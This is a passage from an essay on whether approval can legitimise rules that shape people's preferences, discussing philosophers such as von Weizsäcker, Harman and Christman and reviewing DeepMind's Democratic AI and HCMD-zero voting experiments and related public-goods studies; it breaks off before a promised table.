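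Von Weizsäcker shows that if the cycles are absent and a person's long-run choices do not depend on her initial preferences, a single fixed scale exists. One option ranks higher than another on this scale exactly when a chain of approved changes leads from the second to the first. He proposes using the scale to restore the fixed standard that welfare economics had lost.

### Small steps and refused jumps

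A person can be led far from what she wanted even when there is no cycle. Suppose a single voter's ideal point under policy x is 1 + 0.5x, like the average voter's in the retraining model. At policy 0 her ideal point is 1, so she approves of a move to anywhere between 0 and 2. At policy 1.5 she approves of a move to anywhere between 1.5 and 2. Approved steps take her towards 2, the performatively stable policy, and never past it.

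If her ideal point is instead 1 + 0.9x, the case in which retraining led to a policy of 10, her preferences are adaptive throughout, and she can approve each move in the sequence 0, 1.9, 3.4, 4.6, 5.6 and so on towards 10. She would have refused a direct move from 0 to 5.6, because 5.6 is 4.6 away from her original ideal point of 1, while 0 is only 1 away.

To defend such paths, von Weizsäcker relies on the Improvement Axiom. It holds that people will choose a series of changes over no change if they will welcome each change when it comes, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, accepts this for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but finds it much less plausible for tobacco and alcohol. A smoker's preferences adapt to smoking, and each cigarette may be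 welcome when it comes, but few non-smokers would choose the whole sequence.

Vanberg also argues that the fixed scale could be used to justify coercion. If the end of the path is better, a policymaker might impose it at once on a person who would refuse the jump, as a parent makes a child practise the piano. A defender could reply that every step still needs the person's approval, which would rule out the forced jump but give no protection to the voter on her way to 10.

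Von Weizsäcker is fairly relaxed about approval that comes only after a change has been made. He expects democratic majorities with adaptive preferences to stick to the status quo, and he credits market innovators with launching projects that most people would have rejected beforehand but are glad of afterwards. The comparison with markets supports his case less than it seems to, because people can usually choose not to buy a new telephone they dislike, but taxpayers can't opt out of a tax formula.

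Whether preferences are adaptive is a separate, factual question. As evidence that they are, von Weizsäcker cites habit formation and the long success of Western economies, and he adds in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) that stable and legitimate institutions depend on adaptive preferences. Vanberg replies that evidence against anti-adaptive preferences, which would make behaviour unpredictable, is not by itself evidence for adaptive ones, because other patterns are possible. The claim about legitimacy faces a further difficulty, because people with adaptive preferences come to like good and bad institutions alike. If von Weizsäcker is right about psychology, lasting support is therefore weak evidence of an institution's merits.

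### People who choose what to value

In von Weizsäcker's model preferences drift with consumption. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let people take a hand in the process by adopting a worldview, which then shapes how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview looks at the life she would lead under it and rates that life twice, once by her current worldview and once by the new one. In the notation of the appendix by Bernheim and colleagues, she maximises

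(1 − λ) × U(new worldview, resulting action) + λ × U(current worldview, resulting action)

where λ is the weight she gives to her current outlook. The more flexible her mindset, the lower λ is.

Suppose a player who values self-reliance rates her present way of playing at 6. If she came to value solidarity, she would play differently and rate the result at 10, but her present self rates that result at only 4. Changing is worth 10 − 6λ to her and staying the same is worth 6, so she changes if she is flexible enough that λ is below two-thirds. A player with the same initial outlook who is less flexible than that would keep valuing self-reliance.

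Some people could come to approve of a mechanism by adopting the outlook that makes life under it most satisfying. They have chosen their new preferences, which seems to put them in a better position than people whose preferences changed unnoticed. But they chose from the options the mechanism left open. The theory also describes how a person weighs her own worldviews, and a designer who has to weigh other people's cannot simply infer the right λ from their behaviour.

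### Consent to rules that shape consent

James Buchanan, a founder of constitutional political economy, hoped to judge rules without adding up people's welfare. In his view, a rule gets its legitimacy from the voluntary agreement of the people it governs. Viktor Vanberg, who has developed this approach, calls it choice individualism because it relies on what people choose rather than what an economist thinks would satisfy them. Changing preferences seem harmless on this view, since people can only choose with the preferences they have at the time.

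Consent does not help to choose between rules if the rules help to produce that consent. A group that would consent to rule A after living under A, and to rule B after living under B, will endorse whichever rule came first, even if each act of consent is sincere and free of threats.

Viktor Vanberg requires choices to be informed as well as voluntary, and he sees supplying information as the economist's main contribution. But information can fail to undo an influence. Halpern and colleagues (2013) asked 132 seriously ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the form had comfort care ticked in advance, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 66 per cent when no box was ticked and 43 per cent when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained to the patients how the defaults worked and that they had been assigned at random, and offered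 everyone the chance to switch, which two people did.

The patients may have had no settled ranking that the default could change, or they may have come to feel committed to the box they had chosen. Either way, disclosure made almost no difference, so defenders of consent need to require more than accurate information. Amartya Sen distinguishes between having options and being in control of how one chooses among them, and that control takes time, education and some familiarity with people who live differently. A group could have all of these before it voted on a rule, but they would be harder to guarantee after years under a rule that had also changed the schools.

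### Counting prior voters

The simplest reason to count prior voters' preferences is that they are the people present when the decision has to be made. A surgeon needs a patient's consent before an operation, and gratitude afterwards is no substitute. Requiring prior voters' approval is a demanding standard in the voting model. Judged by average dissatisfaction, they prefer a new policy to the starting policy of 0 only if it lies between 0 and 2. Exposed voters prefer any policy above 0 and up to 4, once it is in force, to a return to 0, so requiring their approval rules out none of these policies.

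But people's prior preferences were also shaped by their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his view because the grapes are out of reach, but he is not aware that this is the cause. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, and with disliking grapes after trying them. People who have never had a say at work may similarly report that they don't want one. A vote held before any change would then help preserve the old arrangement because of preferences that the arrangement produced.

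Elster's cases suggest a way to distinguish preferences learned from experience from those adapted to limited options. A preference learned from experience tends to survive a change in what is available, whereas an adapted one, like the fox's contempt for grapes he can't reach, should fade once the option is available. The check is imperfect because giving people an option also exposes them to it. If people start to want a say once they have one, they may have suppressed the wish before, or the change may have created it.

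A defender of prior voters can concede all of this and still insist on their consent. A surgeon must respect a patient's refusal even if it comes from a childhood fear. The analogy is weaker for groups, because one person's refusal also keeps others in the old arrangement. Prior voters have the strongest claim when a mechanism would be hard to leave or undo, because they would give up something they cannot get back. Their claim is weaker when the old rules kept some of them from imagining alternatives.

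### Counting exposed voters

Exposed voters know the options they are choosing between. John Stuart Mill held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, and the players who voted on the two referees in the investment game fit that description better than any newcomer could. They are also the people the result will affect.

Harman's (2009) *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* is the most direct challenge to the authority of later preferences. It examines the inference from "if I do this, I'll be glad I did" to "so I should do it". In a case from Derek Parfit, a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad, entirely reasonably, that she did not wait. She should still wait, because she could give a child a much better start later. Harman makes the same point about parents who could have their deaf baby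 treated. If they decline, they may later be glad, because they will love their son as he is and the life he has made. She argues that they should still have him treated.

Reasonable people become attached to what they have. Their attachment gives them reason to be glad of the past, but it did not exist when they decided, so it could not count then, and a different choice would have led to different attachments. The girl who waits will also be glad she did, and since she would be glad either way, her gladness is not a reason to favour either choice. The equivalent precaution for a mechanism is to ask what people would have thought of the alternatives after living with them for the same length of time, as well as what they think of the rule they got.

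Later approval still counts for something. Parfit objected that subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons come from her desires, could not explain why her future reasons should matter to her now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in a present decision. Most people would save for an old age in which they expect to care about different things. Exposed voters' attachments to a rule, like the costs that Ciccone's workers had already borne, are also a much stronger reason for keeping it than for having introduced it or for introducing it somewhere else.

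### Requiring approval from both

A designer could require that voters support a mechanism both before and after they are exposed to it. This would prevent the voter's drift towards 10 if prior approval had to cover the whole drift and not just its first step. It would also rule out the smoker's case, and changes that looked attractive until people tried them.

The double requirement settles only the cases where the two groups agree. When prior voters prefer the old rule and exposed voters prefer the new one, as we would expect with adaptive preferences, it keeps the old rule. Had the new rule come first, the same requirement might have protected that one instead, so in practice it favors whichever rule came first.

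Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) replaces the veto with an average. It considers a single person facing a choice that will change her values, such as whether to join the police or work in nature conservation, when she knows that each job tends to change what its recruits care about. Pettigrew treats her past, present and future selves as something like a group. He argues that she should weight the value each self gives to each option and choose the option with the highest total. Past selves may count too, so her earlier commitments can still matter after she stops feeling them.

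Averaging the ratings of a person's earlier and later selves always gives an answer, but that answer depends heavily on the weights. If someone initially rates a new rule 6 points below the old one, then rates it 1 point above in every later year, equal weights for each year's self put the new rule ahead after seven years. Any change that later selves prefer will eventually outweigh the original objection if it lasts long enough. Giving less weight to selves who have little in common with the present one would slow this down. It would also mean that the more thoroughly a mechanism changed people, the less their later ratings would count in its favor, which is attractive. Averaging also requires putting different selves' ratings on a common scale, a comparison von Weizsäcker was trying to avoid.

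Pettigrew can reply that people make such comparisons whenever they choose a career or decide to have children, and that refusing to assign weights usually means giving all the weight to the present self. This reply is stronger for individuals, who govern themselves when they set their own weights, than for electorates. A designer who sets the weights for millions of voters gains considerable power over the result.

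### How the preference was formed

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends on its history. It is hers if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have impaired her ability to reflect. The test is her attitude to how the desire developed, because someone could be content with a desire and still be appalled to learn where it came from.

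To apply this standard to the seven of the hundred voters whose values changed, suppose an independent body explains to them how living under the mechanism caused the change. Four accept the account without regret. Three feel the mechanism has worn them down and no longer want their new views to count. If these three return to the opposing side, the mechanism has the support of 54 of the 95 remaining voters, or 54 of 100 if the leavers are counted as opposed. Even with the leavers counted, only one of the four accepted changes would be needed for a majority.

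However, people receive the explanation after the mechanism has already changed them. A mechanism that led people to value obedience might also lead them to approve of how they came to value it. Christman's second condition deals with part of this problem. If drugs, fear or isolation have damaged a person's capacity to reflect, her acceptance does not count. It is less clear whether her acceptance counts if she reflects well but from premises that the mechanism gave her. One could ask whether her earlier self would have accepted the process, but that again gives authority to prior voters.

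Another way to choose between conflicting preferences is to see which fits better with everything else a person cares about. A man training for a race who smokes at parties and regrets it the next morning probably has more reason to follow his preference not to smoke. The method works when an influence changes one choice but not the rest of a person's outlook. But twenty years under a new economic system may also change a person's ambitions and regrets, and the new preferences could then fit them well.

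Christman's standard is still useful for rejecting preferences, even if it cannot validate them. If people object when they learn how their preferences were changed, a designer needs a very strong justification to keep counting their approval. Acceptance is weaker evidence than objection, but it counts for more when people had access to critics and real alternatives beforehand.

### The argument that no baseline is neutral

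A defender of a mechanism might reply to these worries that every institution shapes its members. Voters' preferences before the mechanism were formed under some other tax, school system and set of property laws, and there are no voters whose preferences formed without institutions. Cass Sunstein makes a version of this argument in *Preferences and Politics* (1991). He points to experiments in which people demand more to give up an object than they would have paid to get it. Giving someone a legal right may therefore make them value that right more. A government that promises only to respect existing preferences is relying on preferences that its own laws helped to form.

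Sunstein is right about the facts, and they defeat the argument for favoring prior voters because their preferences are purer. He uses them to argue that a democracy may sometimes act against existing preferences, such as when those preferences have adapted to unjust limits on people's opportunities, or when citizens support broadcasting standards that they do not follow in their own viewing. Critics worry that this lets officials dismiss any wish they dislike as a product of injustice. Sunstein relies on public deliberation, which offers some protection as long as the institution under review does not also run the debate.

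Some ways of influencing preferences are more objectionable than others. Parents cannot avoid shaping what their children want, but it is still wrong to do it by lying to them. Some influences work only while people are unaware of them, and some remove the alternatives that would let people reconsider. The reason an influence exists also matters. A market may make people more competitive as a by-product of allocating goods. But when a designer retrains a mechanism on approval, a change in voters' values can persist because it raises approval, whether or not anyone intended it. This is a reason to be more suspicious of the resulting votes, even if the mechanism changes values no more than a market does. Computer simulations can test how readily such changes persist under retraining.

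Institutions can be compared even without a neutral starting point, but the verdict may depend on who gives it. Comparing the rankings of people who have lived under different institutions can show whether it does. If the groups that have lived under A, B and C all rank B first, no single institution's influence on its own members explains the result. If each group prefers its own rule, or the rankings form the circle in von Weizsäcker's table, approval cannot determine which institution is best.

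Surveys of people who have lived under different regimes provide some of the rankings that such a comparison needs. The comparison can still mislead if all the institutions share a fault, for example if every society available for comparison has taught women to expect little. It also requires people who have lived under the alternatives, and if one mechanism replaces all its rivals, eventually nobody alive will have lived under any other.

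## Experiments: AI redistribution rules put to a vote

The investment game comes from Democratic AI, a project in which DeepMind researchers trained a neural network to design a sharing rule that would win votes. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results. The researchers recruited 4,776 people in the UK and the US for their first three experiments and paid each up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes of play.

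Each group played 34 rounds. For the first ten there was no referee, and the game split the fund equally. Players then learned that they would try two referees and vote between them. They played ten rounds under each, voted, answered seven questions about the referees and played four more rounds under one of them, chosen at random with odds set by the votes. Some groups played under the AI's rule first and others under its rival first, so that neither rule was always the more recent one when players voted.

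Most groups were unequal. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players were assigned their incomes at random and kept them throughout.

### Three rules for the AI to beat

Koster and colleagues associate the three rival rules with different political philosophies. The strict egalitarian rule splits the money equally, and the libertarian rule returns 1.6 times each player's own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's payout on the fraction of her income she contributed, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 4 gets back as much as one who gives 5 out of 10.

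Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Richer player's payout | Each poorer player's payout |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player ends this round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 she kept. She would have had 10 if she had contributed nothing and 8.8 if she had contributed everything, so the rule gives her no selfish reason to contribute. The others benefit when she does, each getting 8.8 coins if she contributes everything and 6.4 if she contributes nothing.

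People's behavior largely matched this arithmetic. In a first experiment with 756 players, the richer player's contributions fell over time under equal sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat. To win votes, a designer therefore has to be generous to the three poorer players without taking so much from the richer one that she stops contributing.

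When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, because players who contribute the same fraction of their coins also contribute the same number.

### Virtual players and their votes

Koster and colleagues trained the network on virtual players, neural networks that imitate human play, because training it directly on people would have taken too long and cost too much. Each virtual player receives the incomes, contributions and payouts of all four players in the latest round, keeps some memory of earlier rounds, and predicts how likely a person in its position would be to contribute each possible number of coins next. The virtual players' training data came from pilot games with about 4,000 participants.

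Virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was her relative payout, which is what she received from the fund divided by her income. The researchers turned this into a formula for the chance that a virtual player votes for rule A over rule B:

probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

R_A is the player's relative payout under rule A, added up over ten rounds, and R_B is the same for rule B. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between R_A and R_B into a probability of voting for A. If a player with an income of 4 receives 4 more coins in total under A, the difference is 1 and she votes for A 80 per cent of the time. If a player with an income of 10 receives the same 4 extra coins, the difference is 0.4 and the probability is 64 per cent. The same number of extra coins therefore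 raises a poor player's probability of voting for A more than a rich player's.

The designer was a second neural network that set each player's share of the fund based on each round's incomes and contributions. In each of 10,000 updates, the computer simulated 512 games under the designer's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among hand-made rules. The computer then counted the virtual players' votes and adjusted the designer to win more of them.

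The designer could gain votes by dividing a given fund differently or by getting players to contribute more, which enlarged the fund. Training captured both effects because it tracked how payouts in one round affected virtual players' contributions in later rounds. The designer could not gain votes in training by changing what players wanted, because the voting formula was the same before and after every simulated game. Ten rounds under a particular rule could not make a virtual player start caring about equality or stop caring about money. Virtual players also could not leave. Of the four reasons for a rise in approval, only changed outcomes were available to the designer during training.

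The formula also does not fully capture what a selfish player would want, because it ignores the coins she keeps. A player who contributes 10 coins and gets 8.8 back has a higher relative payout than one who keeps all 10 and gets nothing back, even though the contributor ends up with fewer coins. The formula therefore gave the designer some incentive to encourage contributions that did not benefit the contributor.

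The AI designer learned a broadly liberal egalitarian rule, except that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half their income. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the designer no memory, so it treated the same contributions the same way whatever a player had done before. This made the rule simple enough to draw as a chart, and it let a player recover from a selfish round immediately by contributing more in the next.

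### How people voted

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and one of the three rivals. The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. It beat the first two at every level of inequality.

The largest of these margins comes from a slightly uneven comparison. The opening ten rounds also used equal sharing, so players in that part of the experiment had spent 20 rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and ten under the AI's when they voted. Free riding therefore had more time to develop under the egalitarian rule, which lost. The screen also presented the equal split as the "original" earnings, which the referee then altered. Koster and colleagues ran extra sessions in which players tried the libertarian rule after the opening rounds, and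 they say that players still preferred the AI's rule in every condition they checked.

How well the AI rule did against the liberal egalitarian rule depended heavily on how unequal the group was. In the supplement to their preprint, Koster and colleagues report the real votes alongside those of virtual players.

| Income of each poorer player | Real votes for the AI's rule | Virtual players' votes for the AI's rule |
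|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

Across the two most unequal conditions combined, the AI's rule won 47.4 per cent of the vote, close to a tie. In the most unequal condition alone, it lost by 162 votes to 210. The four members of each group had played the same games and tended to vote alike, so these 372 votes are weaker evidence than 372 independent votes would be.

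The virtual players predicted a narrow win for the AI in all five conditions. They imitated contributions well but predicted the size of the vote poorly. An analysis of the real votes by Koster and colleagues suggests why. Each player's relative and absolute payouts and the group's total contributions did not fully explain the AI's advantage over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. Players evidently cared about something that the virtual players' voting formula omitted. It might have been fairness, predictability or even a taste acquired during the game, but nobody had measured the players' tastes beforehand.

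After the vote, players said which referee would be fairer, which would better encourage collaboration and which would leave them personally better off, among other things. Their answers about their own earnings predicted their votes far better than any others, although the answers about fairness and collaboration also helped predict them. Koster and colleagues conclude that people voted mostly, but not entirely, out of self-interest. However, some players may have adjusted their answers to match the vote they had just cast.

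### Rational players and human referees

To test whether imitating people had helped, Koster and colleagues trained another designer on "rational" players, programs that adjusted their contributions from round to round to raise their own earnings. These players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, so the two designers had the same model of what voters wanted but different models of how voters would behave.

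Of 736 people who played under both designers' rules, 57.2 per cent preferred those of the designer trained on imitations of human play. In unequal groups, the rival designer had learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. Under that rule, real players with high incomes soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the poorer players the rule was supposed to favour. In equal groups, the two rules were almost the same and the vote was nearly tied, 71 to 77.

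This is probably the study's clearest evidence that a designer can win votes by anticipating how people will respond. In terms of performative prediction, the successful designer had a better map from each policy to the behaviour it would produce. It could have had that advantage without changing anyone's preferences, since the richer players could have wanted more coins throughout.

The last experiment compared the AI with human referees. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 people who had already played the game, gave them up to an hour of practice on virtual players, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Another 244 people then played under both a human referee and the AI's rule, in groups with incomes of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The AI won 62.4 per cent of the vote. Human referees varied their payouts less in response to contributions than the AI did, and they tended to give too little to poorer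 players who had put in most of what they had.

Players did not know which referee was human. The researchers also slowed the AI to roughly human speed so that players would not prefer it just for saving them time. The human referees practised on three full games and a short refresher, while the AI had learned from more than five million simulated games. Unlike the AI, however, the human referees had the advantage of remembering how each player had behaved in earlier rounds.

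### A vote with nothing to compare it to

Players voted only after playing under the referees, so the 66.2 per cent figure is a level of approval and doesn't show whether approval rose. The researchers could have asked players how they would divide various funds, both before the referees appeared and after the vote, though even those answers would have needed careful interpretation.

Varying the order of the two referees evens out any benefit a rule gets from coming first or last. It doesn't solve this problem, because it can't remove an effect that all 30 rounds have on everyone. If playing many rounds makes people angrier at free riders, whichever referee is in charge, the AI's rule would gain votes in both orders because it punishes free riders more harshly than its rivals do. The same votes could equally come from people who always disliked free riders and had learned which referee punished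 them more harshly.

That gap may not matter much for judging the rule as a policy for this game. The players knew from experience how each rule affected their earnings, they had a financial reason to vote sincerely, and most of them chose the AI's rule. But they voted after ten rounds of each rule and did not vote again after the last four rounds, so the result is little evidence of how people would vote after living under the AI's rule for longer.

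### Retraining on each new vote

For Democratic AI, the researchers hand-picked the rival that the designer trained against and wrote the voting formula themselves. In *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers tried to do without these manual choices. They also objected that the earlier method modelled people's behaviour only once, even though a new rule might change that behaviour.

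HCMD-zero starts with a random sharing rule and repeats three steps. First, new groups of people play two ten-round games and vote for the one they would rather repeat. The researchers then train virtual players on all the data collected so far. Finally, the AI designer improves its rule by competing against a copy of itself for the virtual players' votes. The next groups play under the improved rule.

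The two referees that each group met during training were copies of each other, though the researchers did not tell the players this. The same four people could still have a better second game than first, for example because one player began generously and the others followed. A vote for the second game then shows which outcome the player liked. The voting model learns from many such votes and the full record of incomes, contributions and payouts. It can then predict how players would vote on games played under rules that nobody has tried.

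Within each round of training, the virtual voters' tastes are fixed, as they were in Democratic AI. The full loop allows for change, because if ten rounds under a rule changed what people voted for, their votes would enter the next training set and the designer would adapt to them. But each person played only 20 rounds before the researchers replaced her, so a change in values could influence the designer only if it happened very fast.

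Balaguer and colleagues completed seven cycles with 1,656 people in 414 groups. They stopped when the newest rule no longer won meaningfully more votes than earlier ones in simulated elections. This resembles reaching a performatively stable policy, although it shows only that virtual voters had little preference among the last few versions.

In a final test on new players, HCMD-zero won 54.3 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule (p < 0.06). If players had been indifferent, chance would produce a result this strong almost 6 per cent of the time, so it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. HCMD-zero got at least half the votes at every level of inequality, and players contributed about as much under it as under its rival. Tacchetti and colleagues' description of it as more popular than strong rules devised by humans is confident for a result this close.

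The rule HCMD-zero learned is more impressive than the margin. HCMD-zero started from a random state and was never shown a human design, yet it arrived at a rule close to the liberal egalitarian one, with harsh treatment for richer players who contributed too little. The designer in Democratic AI had reached a similar rule, but it had trained against the liberal egalitarian one.

### Why later groups were harder to predict

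Each cycle of HCMD-zero produced a new set of virtual players, and Balaguer and colleagues tested every set on the data from every cycle. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what people did. Virtual players trained on early groups did progressively worse at predicting how much people in later groups contributed and how they voted.

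Balaguer and colleagues conclude from this only that people's contributions and votes depend on the mechanism they face. The result does not show that the mechanism was changing its voters, because each cycle recruited new participants. Those in the seventh had never played under the first six rules, so those rules could not have changed their values. No one appears in the data both before and after a change of rule, and a difference between two separate groups cannot show that anyone in either group changed.

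The drop in accuracy for contributions is easy to explain without any change in values. Under a random rule, a player who gives 10 coins may get nothing back, so she has little reason to give again. Under a later rule that rewards contributions, she might give all she has. Virtual players trained mostly on the earlier situation will contribute less than she does. Tacchetti and colleagues mention a similar problem with predicting telephone adoption, which can jump once enough people own one. A model trained on the early years would fail to predict the jump, even if everybody had always wanted a telephone that could reach their friends.

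Votes can become harder to predict for a comparable reason. The voting model is linear, so it gives an extra coin the same weight however many coins a player already has. Suppose that people's satisfaction has always been the square root of their payout. Between payouts of 1 and 4 coins, satisfaction rises from 1 to 2, so a straight line through those two points rises by a third of a unit per coin. If a later rule produces payouts of 16 and 25, the line predicts a difference in satisfaction of 3, but the true difference is 1. The model's predictions of how people will vote will be much too confident, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

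Old models would lose some accuracy even if the mechanism had no effect. Balaguer and colleagues compared each old model with the model from the same cycle as the test data. The newer model had trained on the groups used for testing and on more data overall, and from the fourth cycle on it was a larger network. These advantages explain why old models do worse than new ones, but they account less well for the same old model getting steadily worse from one later group to the next. That steady decline suggests that behaviour was shifting along with the rule.

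### Designers and players who adapt to each other

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem. A designer needs good models of people to find a good rule, but the data for those models come from people living under some other, possibly worse, rule. If the designer and the people both keep adjusting, they can behave like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction and collide.

HCMD-zero deals with this by collecting new data after each change. Another approach, called bilevel optimisation, trains the designer and the players in nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated players adapt quickly to a fixed rule. In the outer loop, the designer slowly changes the rule based on the outcomes after many batches of players have adapted. *The Good Shepherd*, a 2022 paper by Balaguer, Koster, Summerfield and Tacchetti, belongs to this line of work. Tacchetti and colleagues report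 that a planner trained with nested loops learned to "shepherd" simulated players towards desirable stable outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other simple games. In the investment game, the same approach produced a rule that raised contributions from simulated players and carried over to new groups of people playing for money.

A designer trained in this way scores each rule on the behaviour the rule will eventually produce. Training therefore searches for a performatively optimal policy, which can score well partly because it changes people. In these games, players change their strategies but not necessarily what they want. Players who learn that cooperating earns them more will cooperate more.

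The training also continually replaces the simulated players, which keeps the process stable because each batch starts afresh. But no player carries over a habit, grudge or acquired taste from an earlier rule, as real citizens would. To model real citizens, a designer would need simulated players who remember earlier rules, and data on how people change under a series of rules.

### When people earn more under a rule they like less

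In Democratic AI, the designer's goal was approval. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025; first released as a preprint in 2024), trained an AI system on earnings alone and asked people afterwards what they thought of it. The study used a game about a common pool, a resource that people share and can use up.

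The pool is a field of up to 200 flowers. In each round a manager hands out flowers to four players, who keep some as coins and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, and the field is lost for good if it falls to zero. If the manager hands out all 200 and the players return 143, the field is full again in the next round and the players have about 57 coins between them. Any player can earn more in the short run by returning less.

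Simple managers did badly. When the manager divided the flowers equally, only 5 per cent of groups kept the field going for 40 rounds. When it divided them in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, 60 per cent did, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round got no flowers in the next, so she had nothing to return and stayed shut out.

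The AI manager, trained on virtual players to maximise total earnings, sustained the field in 65 per cent of groups, and in just over half of those all four players were still active. Earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional manager, and more equal. The AI also cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds before making them a generous offer. It shared the flowers more evenly when the field was full.

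Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copied the second of these habits. With R flowers in the field, the manager shares out the fraction

(R / 200)^22

equally and divides the rest in proportion to what players returned. The large exponent makes the rule strict until the field is nearly full. With 200 flowers everything is shared equally, with 190 about a third is, and with 180 only a tenth. In a direct comparison, people earned about as much under this rule as under the AI, and their earnings were more equal.

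The virtual players had predicted this result, although none of their training data came from the new rule. Their predictions held up better than those of the virtual players in HCMD-zero did with later groups. One likely reason is that the training data here covered a wide range of managers, from equal to proportional to random, and the new rule blended two of those types.

For a third experiment, Koster and colleagues retrained the AI on more data. Players now earned more under the AI than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They still rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions, and they were more eager to play under it again.

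The ratings are weaker evidence of a preference than the votes in the investment game. Each group rated only the manager it had played under, on a five-point scale, so nobody had tried both and chosen between them. The instructions also favoured the simple rule. Its players read how the manager would respond to the size of the field, while the AI's players read only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, which the researchers had intentionally made less informative. The gap might have been smaller if both groups had received equally good explanations, although a rule learned by a neural network is harder to explain.

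Even with these reservations, the result shows that the rule people rate highest can differ from the one that earns them the most. A designer trained on the ratings would have chosen the simple rule, while one trained on earnings would have chosen the AI. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since people may reasonably give up some income for a fairer rule that they can understand.

In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extend the idea to large networks in which each person shares several local pools with neighbours. Their AI planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent, compared with almost none under equal sharing and about half under proportional sharing. They too condensed what the planner had learned into simpler rules. But all the players were simulated, with strategies that evolved according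 to payoffs, so the results concern how cooperation spreads and don't show what people would approve of.

In the fourth experiment of the original common-pool study, participants also played for longer than in the investment game. The 80 groups played three games in a row, averaging 27.5 rounds each. Half were managed by the retrained AI and half by the proportional manager, this time with instructions that explained how much everyone could keep without shrinking the field. Groups under the AI earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose between the first game and the third, while the other groups' earnings fell.

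Koster and colleagues take this to mean that the AI works better as people get to know it. Players' beliefs may have changed, either because they discovered that the manager forgives quickly or because they came to trust the other three members of their group, who stayed the same throughout. A growing taste for cooperation would also raise earnings, so earnings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers collected ratings only in the second and third experiments, when people had played a single game, so it isn't known whether approval of the AI rose along with earnings.

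## Experiments: rules that change how people cooperate and what they vote for

Economists let players choose between hand-written rules well before anyone trained an AI system to design such rules. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 people play a public goods game for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined one of two groups. In one group, players could only contribute their money or keep it. In the other, they could also pay to reward or punish each other after seeing what each member had contributed, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

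In the first round, about a third of the players joined the group with punishment. By the last round, more than nine in ten belonged to it and were contributing almost all they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nearly nothing. If the players had voted on punishment, it would have lost in round 1 and won easily in round 30.

Learning could explain most of this migration. Players could see what people earned in both groups, and the group with punishment earned more once punishment had made free riders contribute, so someone who cared only about money would have moved too. But that person would have had much less reason to punish, since a punisher bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Yet many newcomers began punishing soon after they arrived. They seem to have adopted a norm, a shared view of how members ought to behave. In later experiments where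 players chose their own punishment systems, the economist Ernst Fehr and others also found signs that a common norm guided both contributions and punishment.

People can follow a norm without coming to prefer what it requires. A newcomer may contribute because she expects the others to punish her if she doesn't. Most newcomers raised their contributions in their first round, before being in the group could have changed their values much. The players also chose when to move, so those who moved early may already have been different from those who waited.

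### Votes that a computer overruled

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided the problem of self-selection. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each round with a randomly chosen member of the group. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40 each. A lone defector got 60 and the other player got 10. The students then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. The computer counted the votes in some groups, but in others it ignored them and imposed or withheld the fine at random. Players saw on screen which had happened, then played ten more rounds.

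The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first of those rounds, in groups where the fine applied.

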